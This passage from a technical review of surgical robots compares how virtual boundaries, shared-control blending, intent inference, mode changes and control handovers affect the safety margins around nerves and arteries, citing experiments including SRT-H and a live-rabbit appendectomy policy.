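
| How the robot enforces the boundary | Overshoot | Registration error | Total | What remains of the 2 mm |
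|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spring | 1.00 mm | 1.71 mm | 2.71 mm | Nothing; the bur is 0.71 mm into the nerve |
| Removal of velocity | 0.01 mm | 1.71 mm | 1.72 mm | 0.28 mm |
| Stopping the cutter | 0.50 mm | 1.71 mm | 2.21 mm | Nothing; the bur is 0.21 mm into the nerve |

One robot keeps within the margin and two do not, although all three display "2 mm".

The 1.71 mm is a root-mean-square value, so individual errors can exceed it, though they will seldom point exactly at the nerve. The calculation also ignores bending of the arm, which would matter most for the robot that looks best here, since its 0.01 mm assumes that the tool is exactly where the joints place it. Rigid bone makes registration easier, but it doesn't remove the localisation error that produces the 1.71 mm. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) is therefore too optimistic in saying that, because bone is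 stiff, plans can be registered "without fail and without loss of accuracy".

The ranking of the three robots by overshoot can change with the surgeon's technique. A slow, firm push of 20 N at 2 mm per second takes the spring robot 2 mm past its boundary and the handheld robot only 0.1 mm. With a quick, light movement of 2 N at 40 mm per second, the handheld robot overshoots by 2 mm and the spring robot by about 0.2 mm, ignoring momentum and damping. So a surgeon who has learned to press slowly and firmly against the boundary on one robot could cause harm by doing the same on another.

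The spring can be much softer than 10 N/mm. Souipas and colleagues set the Signature Robot's stiffness between 2.0 and 2.5 N/mm, depending on the direction. At those values, a steady 10 N push would carry the tool 4 to 5 mm past the boundary.

### Choices hidden behind the number

The robots in this example differ only in how they enforce the boundary, but real robots also differ in which parts of the instrument they apply it to. A boundary for the tip of an instrument does not protect tissue from the shaft behind it. *Active Constraints using Vector Field Inequalities for Surgical Robots* (2018) tested this in a simulation of instruments working inside a cylinder. With no boundaries, the shafts hit each other and the moving tool hit the limits of the workspace. Constraining only the shafts kept them apart, but the tool still hit the limits. The path was free of collisions only after the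 researchers added separate constraints for the shafts, the entry point, the walls and the floor, and the tool then followed the surgeon's intended path less closely.

Some differences between robots appear only in narrow passages. Suppose the nerve and an artery lie 6 mm apart and the surgeon wants a 2 mm margin around each, leaving a corridor 2 mm wide. A robot that measures from the edge of a 4 mm bur won't let the bur into the corridor, but one that measures from the centre will, with the loss of clearance described earlier.

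Where two boundaries meet, the result can depend on the order in which the controller handles them. If they meet at less than a right angle, a controller that removes the velocity towards the first boundary and then the velocity towards the second can leave the robot moving into the first again. Handling both boundaries in a single calculation avoids the problem. Errors like this are easy to miss in testing, and an attempt to prove one boundary algorithm safe exposed a flaw in it, as a later section describes.

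Software may also smooth the boundary, because a jagged surface feels rough to the hand and makes the resisting force change direction abruptly. Smoothing also moves the surface, so if the program rounds a right-angled ridge to a radius of 2 mm, the protected zone shrinks at the ridge by (√2 − 1) × 2 mm, or about 0.83 mm.

Smoothing over time causes a similar problem. Position readings jitter, so designers average the most recent ones, but the average is always slightly out of date. At 100 readings a second, an average of the last 11 shows where the tool was 50 milliseconds ago. A tool moving at 10 mm per second has travelled 0.5 mm since then.

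When a boundary follows moving tissue, designers must also choose how to formulate it mathematically. *Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019) compared two formulations of the same instruction, to keep a tool on the correct side of a moving plane. The researchers kept the controller's gains the same and changed only the constraints. With the older formulation, the tool deviated from the plane by 5.27 mm.

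Default values also affect how a boundary behaves. *Haptic-Assisted Collaborative Robot Framework for Improved Situational Awareness in Skull Base Surgery* (2024) describes a test of a drilling robot from Galen Robotics. Resistance began 4 mm from a protected structure, and the robot blocked any approach closer than 1 mm in artificial stone or 0.5 mm in human cadaver bone. For the bone, the engineers also changed how steeply the resistance rose so that surgeons could get closer. A surgeon who moved from the first set-up to the second could therefore bring the drill to half the distance from the same nerve before being stopped, even though the nerve's outline had not changed.

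On robots with a console, the boundary can act on the surgeon's hand controls, on the instrument in the patient, or on both. Abbott and colleagues found that a boundary on the hand controls is better at stopping the surgeon from commanding the instrument into the forbidden zone, while one on the instrument is better at resisting disturbances on that side, such as a knock to the instrument arm.

Finally, the designers have to decide what happens when tracking fails, for instance when an assistant blocks the camera's view. Mako and some other robots track the tool with sensors in the arm's joints, whereas NAVIO and CORI rely on a camera, according to Souipas and colleagues. When the view is blocked, a robot with joint sensors can still compute where its tool is, but not whether the knee has moved. A handheld robot that depends on the camera can determine neither. Stopping the bur at once is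 safe, but irritating if the view is blocked every few minutes. If the software instead keeps using the last known position for 200 milliseconds, a tool moving at 10 mm per second travels 2 mm, which is the whole margin.

### Overshoot on real robots

The most detailed measurements come from the Signature Robot. Souipas and colleagues asked four volunteers with a background in robotics to cut a cylindrical hole 15 mm across in plastic bone. Each volunteer made the cut with no feedback, with a screen that turned red when the tool left the boundary, with the spring force, and with both the screen and the force.

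| Feedback | Average distance past the boundary | Greatest distance, averaged over volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 mm | 3.23 mm |
| Screen | 0.33 mm | 1.57 mm |
| Force | 0.28 mm | 1.43 mm |
| Screen and force | 0.13 mm | 0.57 mm |

The force worked barely better than a colour change on a screen, which is surprising given how much engineering it takes. The volunteers may not have felt it at small depths, where a soft spring pushes back weakly. With only four people, small differences between the rows mean little. The distances also come from the robot's own motor readings, and its position error averaged 0.64 mm when the researchers calibrated it. The table therefore shows how far the tool strayed from the boundary by the robot's calculation, and the actual hole in the plastic could be somewhere else.

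In a further test with the same spring formula, an operator drew a boundary in the air with a tracked scalpel, then moved the tool across it without cutting anything. The tool went an average of 2.70 mm past the boundary, about ten times as far as when cutting with force feedback. One likely reason is that the uncut plastic around the hole also held the bur back in the cutting test. The researchers also left out crossings that lasted less than a tenth of a second, which would tend to raise the average.

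They then replaced the spring with a force that acts before the tool reaches the boundary and grows as the distance *d* shrinks:

*F* = *ψ*/*d*²

The constant *ψ* sets the strength. Over ten repetitions the tool never crossed the boundary, although the operator pushed no harder than in normal use. In the plotted run, the force peaked at 5.9 N with the tool still 4.11 mm short of the boundary. So on the same robot, with boundaries drawn the same way, one formula let the tool go almost 3 mm too far and another stopped it about 4 mm too early. Early stopping protects the nerve, but a surgeon who needs to remove bone to within 2 mm of it would find about 6 mm still there.

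When robots that remove velocity cut real bone, they overshoot the boundary by much more than the calculated 0.01 mm. In *A cooperatively-controlled image guided robot system for skull base surgery* (Kazanzides, Xia and colleagues, 2008), the drill cut about 1 mm past the boundary on average and 2.5 mm at most. *An integrated system for planning, navigation and robotic assistance* (Xia, Baird and colleagues, 2008) reported typical overcuts of 1 to 2 mm with the same robot in cadaver heads, and a maximum of about 3 mm. These figures include registration error, calibration error and bending, as well as any failure to enforce the boundary. The risk to the nerve depends only on the total overcut, which here could use up the entire 2 mm margin.

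Vossel, Theisgen and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating the stopping position in *Accuracy Evaluation of Image-Based Virtual Fixtures in Robotic Laminectomy*. Laminectomy removes bone from the back of a vertebra, close to the membrane around the spinal cord. The researchers scanned a small wooden block, set its lower edge as the boundary and measured the edge's true position with a laser. Then they removed the block and guided the tool down by hand until the robot stopped it. With the patient's tracking marker mounted close to the tool, the average error was 0.14 mm. With the marker farther away it was 0.42 mm, and the largest error was 0.59 mm. The researchers attributed the difference to a slight rotation in the registration. For comparison, the membrane is 0.27 to 0.35 mm thick. The tool cut nothing, so the results don't include the effect of milling forces.

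Published accuracy figures for knee robots usually don't show whether a cut went past the planned surface. *Kinematically aligned total knee arthroplasty via subvastus approach*, a description of surgery with Mako, gives bone cuts within 0.5 mm of the target thickness, which the surgeon checks with callipers. In *High-precision universality*, a test of a newer robot on artificial bones, the average error was between 0.34 and 0.57 mm, depending on the cut and the operator. Those averages ignore direction, so a cut 0.5 mm too shallow counts the same as one 0.5 mm too deep, even though only the deep one has passed the planned surface.

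### Why designers choose differently

A stiffer simulated spring is better at keeping the tool from pushing through the boundary, but it can also start to shake. The motors hold the same force between two position readings. As the surgeon backs out of the wall, the force therefore stays too high until the next reading, and the wall returns slightly more energy than the surgeon put in. This surplus grows with the spring's stiffness and the sampling period, and if friction and damping do not absorb it, the tool vibrates against the boundary. Abbott and colleagues asked people with large and small hands to provoke the shaking on purpose and recorded the stiffest wall that nobody could destabilise. They call stability and effectiveness conflicting goals on robots of this type.

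A robot that enforces a boundary by removing velocity towards it can make the boundary feel infinitely stiff, and it moves only when the surgeon pushes. A boundary that acts like a spring stores energy when compressed and can throw the tool back when the surgeon relaxes. The stiff arm is slow and heavy, which steadies the hand but can be tiresome over a long operation. Its joints also flex under load, so the tool can cross the boundary even when the motors have not. On a test rig with one direction of movement, Abbott's group could prevent this by shifting the boundary according to the robot's momentum and the likely response of the hand, which makes the real margin vary from moment to moment.

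Some robots stop the cutter at the boundary instead of the surgeon's hand, mainly to keep the robot small. Surgeons can feel a boundary force only if it stands out from the cutting forces, which Souipas and colleagues put at 14 to 23 N for grinding pig skull and 25 to 75 N for drilling cattle bone. Motors that strong suit a machine like Mako, which takes up about a square metre of floor, but would make a handheld tool heavy. The Signature Robot, at 1.9 kg, is an attempt to combine a boundary force the surgeon can feel with low weight.

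Designers also disagree about whether the surgeon should be able to push through the boundary. A firm boundary protects against a slip of the hand, but if a registration error has put it in the wrong place, it also keeps the surgeon away from bone that has to come out. Abbott and colleagues describe an experiment on a related kind of virtual fixture that guides the tool along a path. Strong guidance made people more accurate on the path, but it made them slower and slightly less accurate when the task required them to leave it, as they would have to if the software had misplaced the path.

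The Galen experiment grew out of the same dilemma. Earlier robots enforced a hard 3 mm margin around critical structures, and surgeons breached it so often that they lost time reactivating the robot. The newer design scales its resistance to how hard the surgeon pushes. When drilling the artificial stone, a medical student damaged the model of the inner ear without this resistance but not with it, while two experienced surgeons did no damage either way. The student also removed about 1.6 times as much material with the resistance on, presumably because they felt more confident, whereas the surgeons removed about the same amount in both conditions. With only three participants, this evidence is little more than anecdotal, but a trainee who drills more boldly because of the boundary could do more damage if it is in the wrong place.

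## Shared control, changes of mode and handing back control

A robot that steers a needle towards the next stitch needs an estimate of what the surgeon is trying to do, whereas a virtual boundary can restrain the surgeon's hand without one. Surgeons can't stop to enter every destination, so researchers have built software that infers the destination from the surgeon's hand movements and then adds the robot's own movement. This is a form of shared control, in which surgeon and robot both move the instrument at the same time.

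Simpler kinds of shared control involve no guessing. Yip and Das count the Steady-Hand Robot as an example because it corrects for tremor while the surgeon directs every movement.

### Inferring the surgeon's goal

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, describe a common approach, which they tested on assistive robot arms. The software holds a list of possible goals, each with a probability, and assumes that the person is moving fairly efficiently towards one of them. After each movement it updates the probabilities:

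P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a surgeon could be heading for entry point A on the left or B on the right, and the software gives each a probability of 0.5. The surgeon's hand then moves left. In the software's model, this movement is four times as likely if the target is A as it is if the target is B, so the probability of A rises to 0.8. A second movement of the same kind raises it to about 0.94. If A and B instead lie close together in the same direction, every movement fits both about equally well, and the probabilities hardly change until the needle has almost arrived.

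Many systems give no help until they can predict the user's goal with a set level of confidence. Javdani and colleagues tested one such system with people who used a joystick to guide a fork to a bite of food. The system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the required confidence and helped only 31% of the time. Their own method moved towards all the likely bites at once, and people finished faster and used the joystick less.

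A more serious problem arises when the surgeon's goal is missing from the software's list of possible goals. The probabilities of the listed goals still add up to one, so the software can become almost certain of a goal the surgeon never had. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that detects when none of its known goals explains the person's input, and then gives back control. It outperformed earlier methods in those cases, though the tests did not involve surgery.

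Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, infer the surgeon's intent at two levels. They used the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of da Vinci. Every stitch has four stages: positioning the needle, pushing it through, pulling it out and handing it to the other instrument. A classifier examines the last three seconds of movement and picks one of these stages or "other". A second program estimates where the surgeon is heading by treating the hand as if a damped spring connected it to its destination:

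*F* = *L*₁ × (*g* − *x*) − *L*₂ × *v*

Here *F* is the force the surgeon applies, *x* the current position, *v* the velocity and *g* the destination. *L*₁ is the assumed stiffness of the spring and *L*₂ its damping. The software measures the force and the movement and works out *g*. As an illustration, if the hand is barely moving, a push of 5 N puts the destination 10 mm ahead when *L*₁ is 0.5 N/mm, but only 5 mm ahead when *L*₁ is 1 N/mm. The inferred destination therefore depends on the model as well as on the surgeon's hand.

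### Blending two commands

Once the robot has a goal, it computes its own command and combines it with the surgeon's. The usual rule is a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − *a*) × *u*ₛ + *a* × *u*ᵣ

In this formula, *u*ₛ is the velocity the surgeon commands, *u*ᵣ is the velocity the robot's software proposes, and *u* is the velocity the instrument receives. The weight *a* runs from 0, where the surgeon has full control, to 1, where the surgeon's command has no effect. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that switching control outright between person and machine is a special case of blending in which *a* is always 0 or 1.

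Suppose the surgeon wants to move the tool left at 10 mm per second, but the software has inferred the wrong goal and commands 10 mm per second to the right.

| Weight *a* | Surgeon's contribution | Robot's contribution | Resulting movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 mm/s left | None | 10 mm/s left |
| 0.3 | 7 mm/s left | 3 mm/s right | 4 mm/s left |
| 0.5 | 5 mm/s left | 5 mm/s right | None |
| 0.6 | 4 mm/s left | 6 mm/s right | 2 mm/s right |
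| 1 | None | 10 mm/s right | 10 mm/s right |

With *a* at 0.6, the tool moves away from where the surgeon is steering it. If the nerve lies 2 mm to the right, the tool reaches it in one second. The surgeon would have to command more than 15 mm per second to the left to move the tool left.

The error is harder to recognise when *a* is 0.3, because the tool moves in the right direction and only seems sluggish. To get the intended 10 mm per second, the surgeon has to push harder and command about 18.6. If the software then corrects its guess and also commands 10 mm per second to the left while the surgeon is still compensating, the tool suddenly speeds up to 16.

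Blending can also fail when both commands are safe. Javdani and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of the method, because nothing checks the combined movement before the robot carries it out. For example, if an artery lies straight ahead, the surgeon might steer round it to the left, at 8 mm per second forwards and 6 mm per second sideways, while the robot steers round it to the right at the same speeds. With equal weights, the sideways movements cancel and the tool heads straight for the artery at 8 mm per second.

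Some robots, including the suturing system built by Hu and colleagues, blend destinations instead of velocities. If the surgeon's destination is 10 mm to the left and the robot's is 10 mm to the right, a weight of 0.6 on the robot's destination sends the tool to a point 2 mm to the right, where it stops. With the same weight, a robot that blends velocities would keep drifting to the right for as long as both commands lasted, so the error would grow.

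### Where the weight comes from

Designers base the robot's calculation of *a* on quite different kinds of evidence. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Human-Robot Shared Control for Surgical Robot Based on Context-Aware Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, the weight depends on a neural network that classifies the camera image. The task was to move a peg between marked positions with the da Vinci Research Kit. When the network classifies the scene as travel to the next target, the robot has full control of the tool's position. When it detects work at a target or with both instruments, the surgeon has full control. In between, the system blends the surgeon's and the robot's commands.

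Control switches completely only when the new context is more probable than the old one by at least 50 percentage points, for instance 75% against 25%. Zhang and colleagues note that this threshold can be adjusted for other tasks. In their user studies, shared control significantly reduced completion time and how far the hand controls moved. The team gave the robot the travel phase because it requires less precision, which is reasonable for pegs, but inside a patient the route between two targets may run close to a nerve.

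Hu and colleagues base the weight on whether the cameras can detect the tracking markers on the instrument and beside the wound. The software keeps two running scores, one for readings in which it finds at least one marker and one for readings in which it finds none. The weight is the first score divided by the sum of both, so scores of 40 and 10 give 0.8. The weight measures confidence in the cameras, so it can be high even when the robot is helping with the wrong stage of the stitch.

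For example, a surgeon who is still positioning the needle may want to slide it along the wound to a better entry point. If the classifier mistakes this for pushing, the robot pulls the needle back towards the planned entry point, and pulls harder when the markers are clearly visible. Hu and colleagues found that the classifier sometimes confused positioning with pushing. The safeguard for unexpected movements is the category "other", for which the robot adds no pull, but the classifier recognised this category least accurately.

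### Experiments with confidence-based control

Hu and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, eight people without experience of the system guided a needle to four entry points. Four participants used ordinary control and four used shared control. Reaching a point and inserting the needle took 61.9 seconds on average with ordinary control and 36.1 seconds with shared control. The weight given to the robot's input rose to 0.8 on a fixed schedule, so the study tested the assistance but not the confidence calculation.

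The second study used the full system. Seven novices, a fifth-year medical student and a neurosurgeon each sewed four stitches in artificial tissue under both kinds of control. All had trained for eight 20-minute sessions. The researchers measured how far the needle tilted from the correct perpendicular angle as the participant pushed it through.

| Participants | Needle angle error, ordinary control | Needle angle error, shared control | Time per stitch, ordinary control | Time per stitch, shared control |
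|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven novices, average | 28.8° | 7.3° | 223 s | 156 s |
| Medical student | 22.0° | 4.3° | 215 s | 181 s |
| Neurosurgeon | 34.5° | 2.2° | 290 s | 218 s |

These are large improvements, but the conditions favoured the robot. The researchers gave participants a flat display and added a delay of 50 milliseconds to emphasise the difference between what the person and the robot could sense. Participants could also press a pedal to make the robot turn the needle to the correct angle. This function does not require the robot to infer intent, and it may explain much of the gain in accuracy.

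The classifier was right 81% of the time in validation, but only about 66% of the time when the novices used it, and 67% for the medical student and the neurosurgeon. All the training data came from one experienced user, and Hu and colleagues think the participants' different styles and slower pace contributed to the drop. The overall results were still good, so many of the wrong classifications probably did little harm in this task. In an operation, the harm would depend on what was next to the needle.

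Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2019), in *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)*, divided control between the operator and the robot according to their measured performance. STAR cut a pattern in pig fat with an electrically heated tool, while blood hid part of the pattern. They first measured how accurately the operator and the robot each followed the pattern alone, then used the results to build a model of confidence in each and a rule for dividing control. Compared with purely manual control, shared control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% and reduced the operator's working time to 44% of the manual time, so the main benefit was a lower workload for the operator. The model's reliability depends on how closely the test conditions match the operation, since smoke or a different tissue could affect the robot more than the blood did.

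A robot's confidence can also determine when it needs a person's attention. *A Confidence-Based Supervised-Autonomous Control Strategy for Robotic Vaginal Cuff Closure* (Kam, Saeidi and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to sewing up the top of the vagina after the uterus has been removed. Cho and colleagues' review presents it as an example of a robot communicating its certainty to guide human oversight. The surgeon's role is closer to supervision than to continuous steering. A later system, described in *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023), plans the stitches to minimise collisions between the suturing tool and the tissue, and tracks the tissue without markers.

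*Programming by Demonstration for Shared Control with an Application in Teleoperation* (2018) studied a method outside surgery that based the robot's contribution on confidence in both the automation and the operator. Users preferred this method, but their completion times did not improve. Surgeons' approval of a shared-control system is therefore weak evidence that it performs better.

### When the same movement has different effects

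A robot can usually do more things than its controls can command at once, so designers need modes, which determine what a given input does. The feeding arm used by Javdani and colleagues had a joystick with only two directions of movement, so the user had to switch between three modes to control the whole arm.

Mode confusion occurs when someone believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. On da Vinci, the clutch temporarily disconnects the hand controls from the instruments so the surgeon can move their hands to a more comfortable position. According to *Robotic Surgery in Gynecology*, from the urogynaecology society AUGS, the foot pedals and clutch are also used to control the camera, activate energy sources, focus and switch between arms. The same hand movement can therefore move an instrument, the camera or nothing, depending on the mode.

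Motion scaling changes how far the instrument moves for a given hand movement. At a ratio of 3 to 1, a 6 mm hand movement moves the instrument 2 mm, and at 1 to 1 it moves the instrument 6 mm. A surgeon who makes this movement believing the ratio is 3 to 1 when it is 1 to 1 will move the instrument 4 mm too far, which is twice the margin around the nerve.

Much of the research on mode confusion comes from aviation, where pilots have misread what an autopilot was doing. The surgical evidence here concerns a related problem, the mismatch between hand and instrument positions that clutching can leave. *Ergonomic hand positioning overcomes visual perception mismatch in nonsimulated robotic colorectal surgery* (Wong, Lim and colleagues, 2024) compared videos of a surgeon's hands with videos of the instruments in 24 consecutive bowel operations. On 51 occasions, the surgeon worked for more than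 a minute with the hands at different relative heights from the instruments. In five of these, the higher hand controlled the lower instrument. The mismatches did not appear to impede the surgery.

The surgeon was the study's lead author and had performed more than 150 such operations, so the result may not apply to beginners. Wong and colleagues contrast this result with a simulation in which 45 people passed a peg between instruments. A 10 cm mismatch between the hand controls and the instruments made novices slower and more likely to drop the peg. The researchers suggest that those participants had no time to adapt because the mismatch was there from the start. A surgeon who suddenly takes over from an autonomous robot may be in a similar position.

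A surgeon who presses a pedal to change the mode at least knows that it is changing. In the peg experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the neural network changes the mode. While the tool travels to the next target, moving the hand controls sideways has no effect on it, but turning them still rotates it. A surgeon who noticed the rotation could reasonably conclude that they also controlled the tool's position. Designers can set out such modes and the permitted changes between them in a state diagram, but the surgeon still needs to know which mode is active.

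### Handing control back to the surgeon

Even a robot that works by itself sometimes needs help. When STAR stitched pig intestine in an early experiment, the people supervising it occasionally reached in, as IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reported. If the surgeon sits at a console, taking over means reconnecting the hand controls to a tool that has been moving without them. A typical handover has five steps:

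1. *Trigger.* The surgeon requests control, or the software detects something it can't handle.
2. *Stop.* The robot brings the tool to rest.
3. *Comparison.* The software compares the position and angle of the hand control with those of the tool, allowing for motion scaling. They seldom match, because the tool has moved and the hand control has not.
4. *Connection.* The software links the hand control to the tool.
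5. *Takeover.* The surgeon's movements drive the tool, and on some robots the forces at the tool also reach the surgeon's hand.

Linking the surgeon's hand control to the tool can make the tool jump. *Interaction Control for Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Ferraguti, 2015), a doctoral thesis from a European project on automatic needle insertion and suturing, analyses a common method in which the controller acts like a spring and damper between the two. If they are 40 mm apart when the link starts and the spring's stiffness is 0.5 N/mm, a force of 20 N suddenly pulls on both. The surgeon feels a tug, and the tool moves without a command. Ferraguti considers this too dangerous for surgery because the tool may be close to an organ.

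Motors can prevent the jump by moving the hand control into line with the tool before the two are connected. The surgeon has to wait while this happens, which may be intolerable in an emergency, and the control can become unstable if the surgeon grabs it too early.

Another solution is to keep the mismatch and treat it as the spring's natural length. The spring then exerts no force at the moment of connection, and the surgeon can start immediately. But their hand stays offset from the tool by 40 mm, so they must compensate mentally, and the forces they feel are misleading.

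Ferraguti's own method removes the mismatch gradually. The spring's natural length shrinks from 40 mm to zero, which draws the surgeon's hand towards the correct position. Meanwhile, the software keeps the tool disconnected, because the shrinking spring would otherwise pull on it too. The software connects the tool only when the distance between hand and tool and the spring's remaining length are both small enough.

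The designer chooses how quickly the spring shrinks and how small it must be before the surgeon gains control. Suppose it shrinks steadily over two seconds and the surgeon's hand follows perfectly. With a threshold of 2 mm, the surgeon gains control after 1.9 seconds. Raising the threshold to 10 mm reduces the wait to 1.5 seconds, but the surgeon then has to deal with unwanted forces while the last 10 mm disappears. Two robots using this method could therefore respond differently to the same request for control. During the wait, the surgeon can feel the hand control pulling and may assume that the tool is already following.

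Shrinking the spring can also add energy to the system and make it unstable. To prevent this, Ferraguti's software keeps a running total of available energy, called an energy tank. It adds the energy that damping removes from the movement and subtracts the energy used to produce the handover forces. If the tank runs too low, the software sets the connecting force to zero, which keeps the system stable but temporarily cuts the surgeon's link to the tool.

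Similar problems arise when staff guide an arm by hand to insert an instrument and the surgeon then takes over from a console. *Event based Adaptive Control of 7 DoF Serial Robot for Teleoperated MIS* (2018) reports a smooth, stable transition between these two modes in a laboratory.

A smooth connection doesn't ensure that the surgeon understands the situation they are taking over. Cho and colleagues note that a supervising surgeon must stay aware of what is happening and judge the robot's performance quickly. They look for ways to support this in semi-autonomous cars, which monitor the driver's attention and hand over control in stages. The comparison is imperfect because a driver may have to take over a moving car in traffic, whereas a surgical robot can often stop and hold still first. That gives the surgeon time to look around, unless the patient is bleeding or the tissue is moving against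 the tool.

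## Spoken instructions and learned behaviour

A surgeon who sees an autonomous robot making a mistake may be able to correct it by speaking, without taking over the controls. An instruction such as "Move the left gripper closer to me" takes two seconds to say but contains no coordinates, so the robot has to find the gripper in the camera image, work out whose viewpoint "me" refers to and choose a distance.

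Recent research systems use two models. A high-level model chooses the next step from images and words, and a learned policy turns that step into movement.

### How SRT-H turns words into movement

The main example is the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), from Johns Hopkins University and its partners. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it to do part of a gallbladder removal. In this operation, the surgeon clips shut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, then cuts between the clips.

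SRT-H controls a da Vinci robot, with a planner as the high-level model. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, it works like this:

1. Every three seconds, the planner receives the five most recent images from the endoscope, the camera that shows the operating area.
2. It produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", and a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right". It also sets a flag that indicates whether the robot needs correcting.
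3. If the flag is on, the corrective instruction goes to the learned policy. Otherwise the task instruction does.
4. The policy combines that one sentence with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.

Because the two models communicate in ordinary sentences, a person can intervene between them. ZME Science reports that people can override SRT-H by voice or touchscreen. The surgeon's instruction then in effect replaces the one the planner would have written.

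Both models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. People operated the robot for around 17 hours on gallbladders from 34 pigs, and annotators labelled each step and each correction. The dataset contains roughly 16,000 labelled sequences according to the summary, but about 18,000 demonstrations according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover.

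### Eight gallbladders out of eight

The team tested SRT-H outside the body on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 steps on every gallbladder, correcting itself about six times on each. Nobody took over or corrected it, but people loaded the clips and changed the instruments while the robot paused. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly and covered less distance than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer.

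Axel Krieger, one of the developers, called this "really a full procedure". The project page more specifically describes the clipping and cutting portions of the operation.

Eight trials can't establish a high success rate. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still succeed in all eight trials about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). Long operations also require each step to be very reliable. If each of 17 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds 84% of the time.

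The 100% success rate also reflects only how each trial ended, not what happened along the way. In one video on the project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the planner corrects it. With six corrections on each of eight gallbladders, the robot was somewhere it should not have been about 48 times. These errors did no harm on dead pig tissue, but in a patient a badly placed instrument could tear something before the correction arrives.

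Other teams' definitions of success have similar gaps. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical policies in simulation, gives written criteria for the same gallbladder steps. The criteria for the first clip cover where the arms go and whether the clip stays on the duct, but set no limit on force or on distance from other tissue. In *FlowScope* (2026), a policy succeeds if it picks up a needle within three tries. That standard is reasonable on a bench, but failed tries would matter inside a patient.

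For the intent gap, the most important limitation of the eight trials is that the planner, rather than a surgeon, wrote the instructions. The result shows that two models trained together can finish a task together, but not how often the robot would do what a surgeon had in mind when speaking to it.

The planner correctly predicted the next step 97% of the time and the need for a correction 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction from 18 kinds of movement only 70% of the time. The robot could still finish its task, probably because the planner runs again three seconds later and can replace a bad correction.

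Conditions in the trials were also easier than in a living body, where tissue bleeds and moves with each breath. When the team used red dye to simulate blood, SRT-H still performed well, although its training had not included dyed tissue. The wrist cameras are currently too bulky to fit through the small openings used in keyhole surgery.

### Learned policies in live animals

The strongest result from 2026 comes from Seoul, where Yee, Oh and colleagues trained a policy to remove the appendix from live rabbits (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. The policy then operated on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts tissue with an electric current. It completed three of the four operations.

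The surgeon instructed this robot by pressing keys, not by speaking. Each key press selected one of the operation's four phases: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut and cutting. Yee and colleagues had intended a second model to recognise the phase from the video, but it failed with the endoscope used in the live operations. The electrosurgical instrument had its own safeguards. Current could flow only if the policy requested it twice in a row with enough confidence, the jaws were closed, and the operator had armed the system and released an interlock.

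Live tissue makes this a harder test than SRT-H's, although the surgeon took over some of the planner's tasks. With only four animals, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

Automatic camera control is a less risky use of the same kind of learning, because an error about the surgeon's intent usually results in a bad picture rather than the injury a cutting instrument could cause. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations on living subjects. The system recognises the phase of the operation and what the surgeon is doing, then adjusts the view. It was associated with a lower workload for the surgeon than a human assistant was.

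### Why a learned policy is harder to check than a boundary

An engineer can find a robot's 2 mm boundary in the software, change it to 3 mm and predict the effect. They can also guide the tool to the boundary and measure where it stops, as Vossel and colleagues did with their wooden block. A learned policy has no single number that an engineer can look up and change in this way. The image model in the rabbit experiment has 85.7 million parameters, of which training adjusted 7.1 million, and none of them represents "lift" on its own. The only practical way to find out how the policy responds to an instruction is to run it in many situations and observe the results.

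The usual shortcut for evaluating a policy is to compare the movements it predicts with those the surgeon made in recordings held back from training. Yee and colleagues ran 31 designs in a simulator and counted how often the robot pushed so hard that the instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point. Designs that matched the recordings more closely tended to be less safe. One likely reason is that recordings of a skilled surgeon contain few of the awkward positions that a policy can end up in. The deliberate mistakes in SRT-H's training address the same problem.

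Small design decisions had large effects in those simulations. Replacing the standard image model with another reduced unsafe behaviour roughly tenfold. The instruments' sensor readings arrived with different delays, and when the researchers did not correct for this, success at lifting the appendix fell from 81% to 19%. They also withheld information about how far the jaws were open. A policy given this information learned to keep closing jaws that were already closed, because that pattern is common in the demonstrations.

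The policy also learns what words mean from the demonstrations. SRT-H's training labels refer to a "left tube", which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* identifies as the duct. To a surgeon, the duct is a particular structure, wherever it appears on the screen. If the duct was on the left in every demonstration, the policy could have learned to look for either the tube on the left or the tube that looks like a duct. Both would produce the same behaviour in testing and differ only in a patient whose duct appears on the right. The robot might then, without warning, clip the artery when asked for the left tube.

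Retraining the robot on more data can alter millions of parameters at once, so a surgeon who has learned how it responds to a phrase may get a different response after an update. Testers can't recheck only the part that changed, as they could if someone had edited one boundary setting.

### Ambiguous, misread or badly executed

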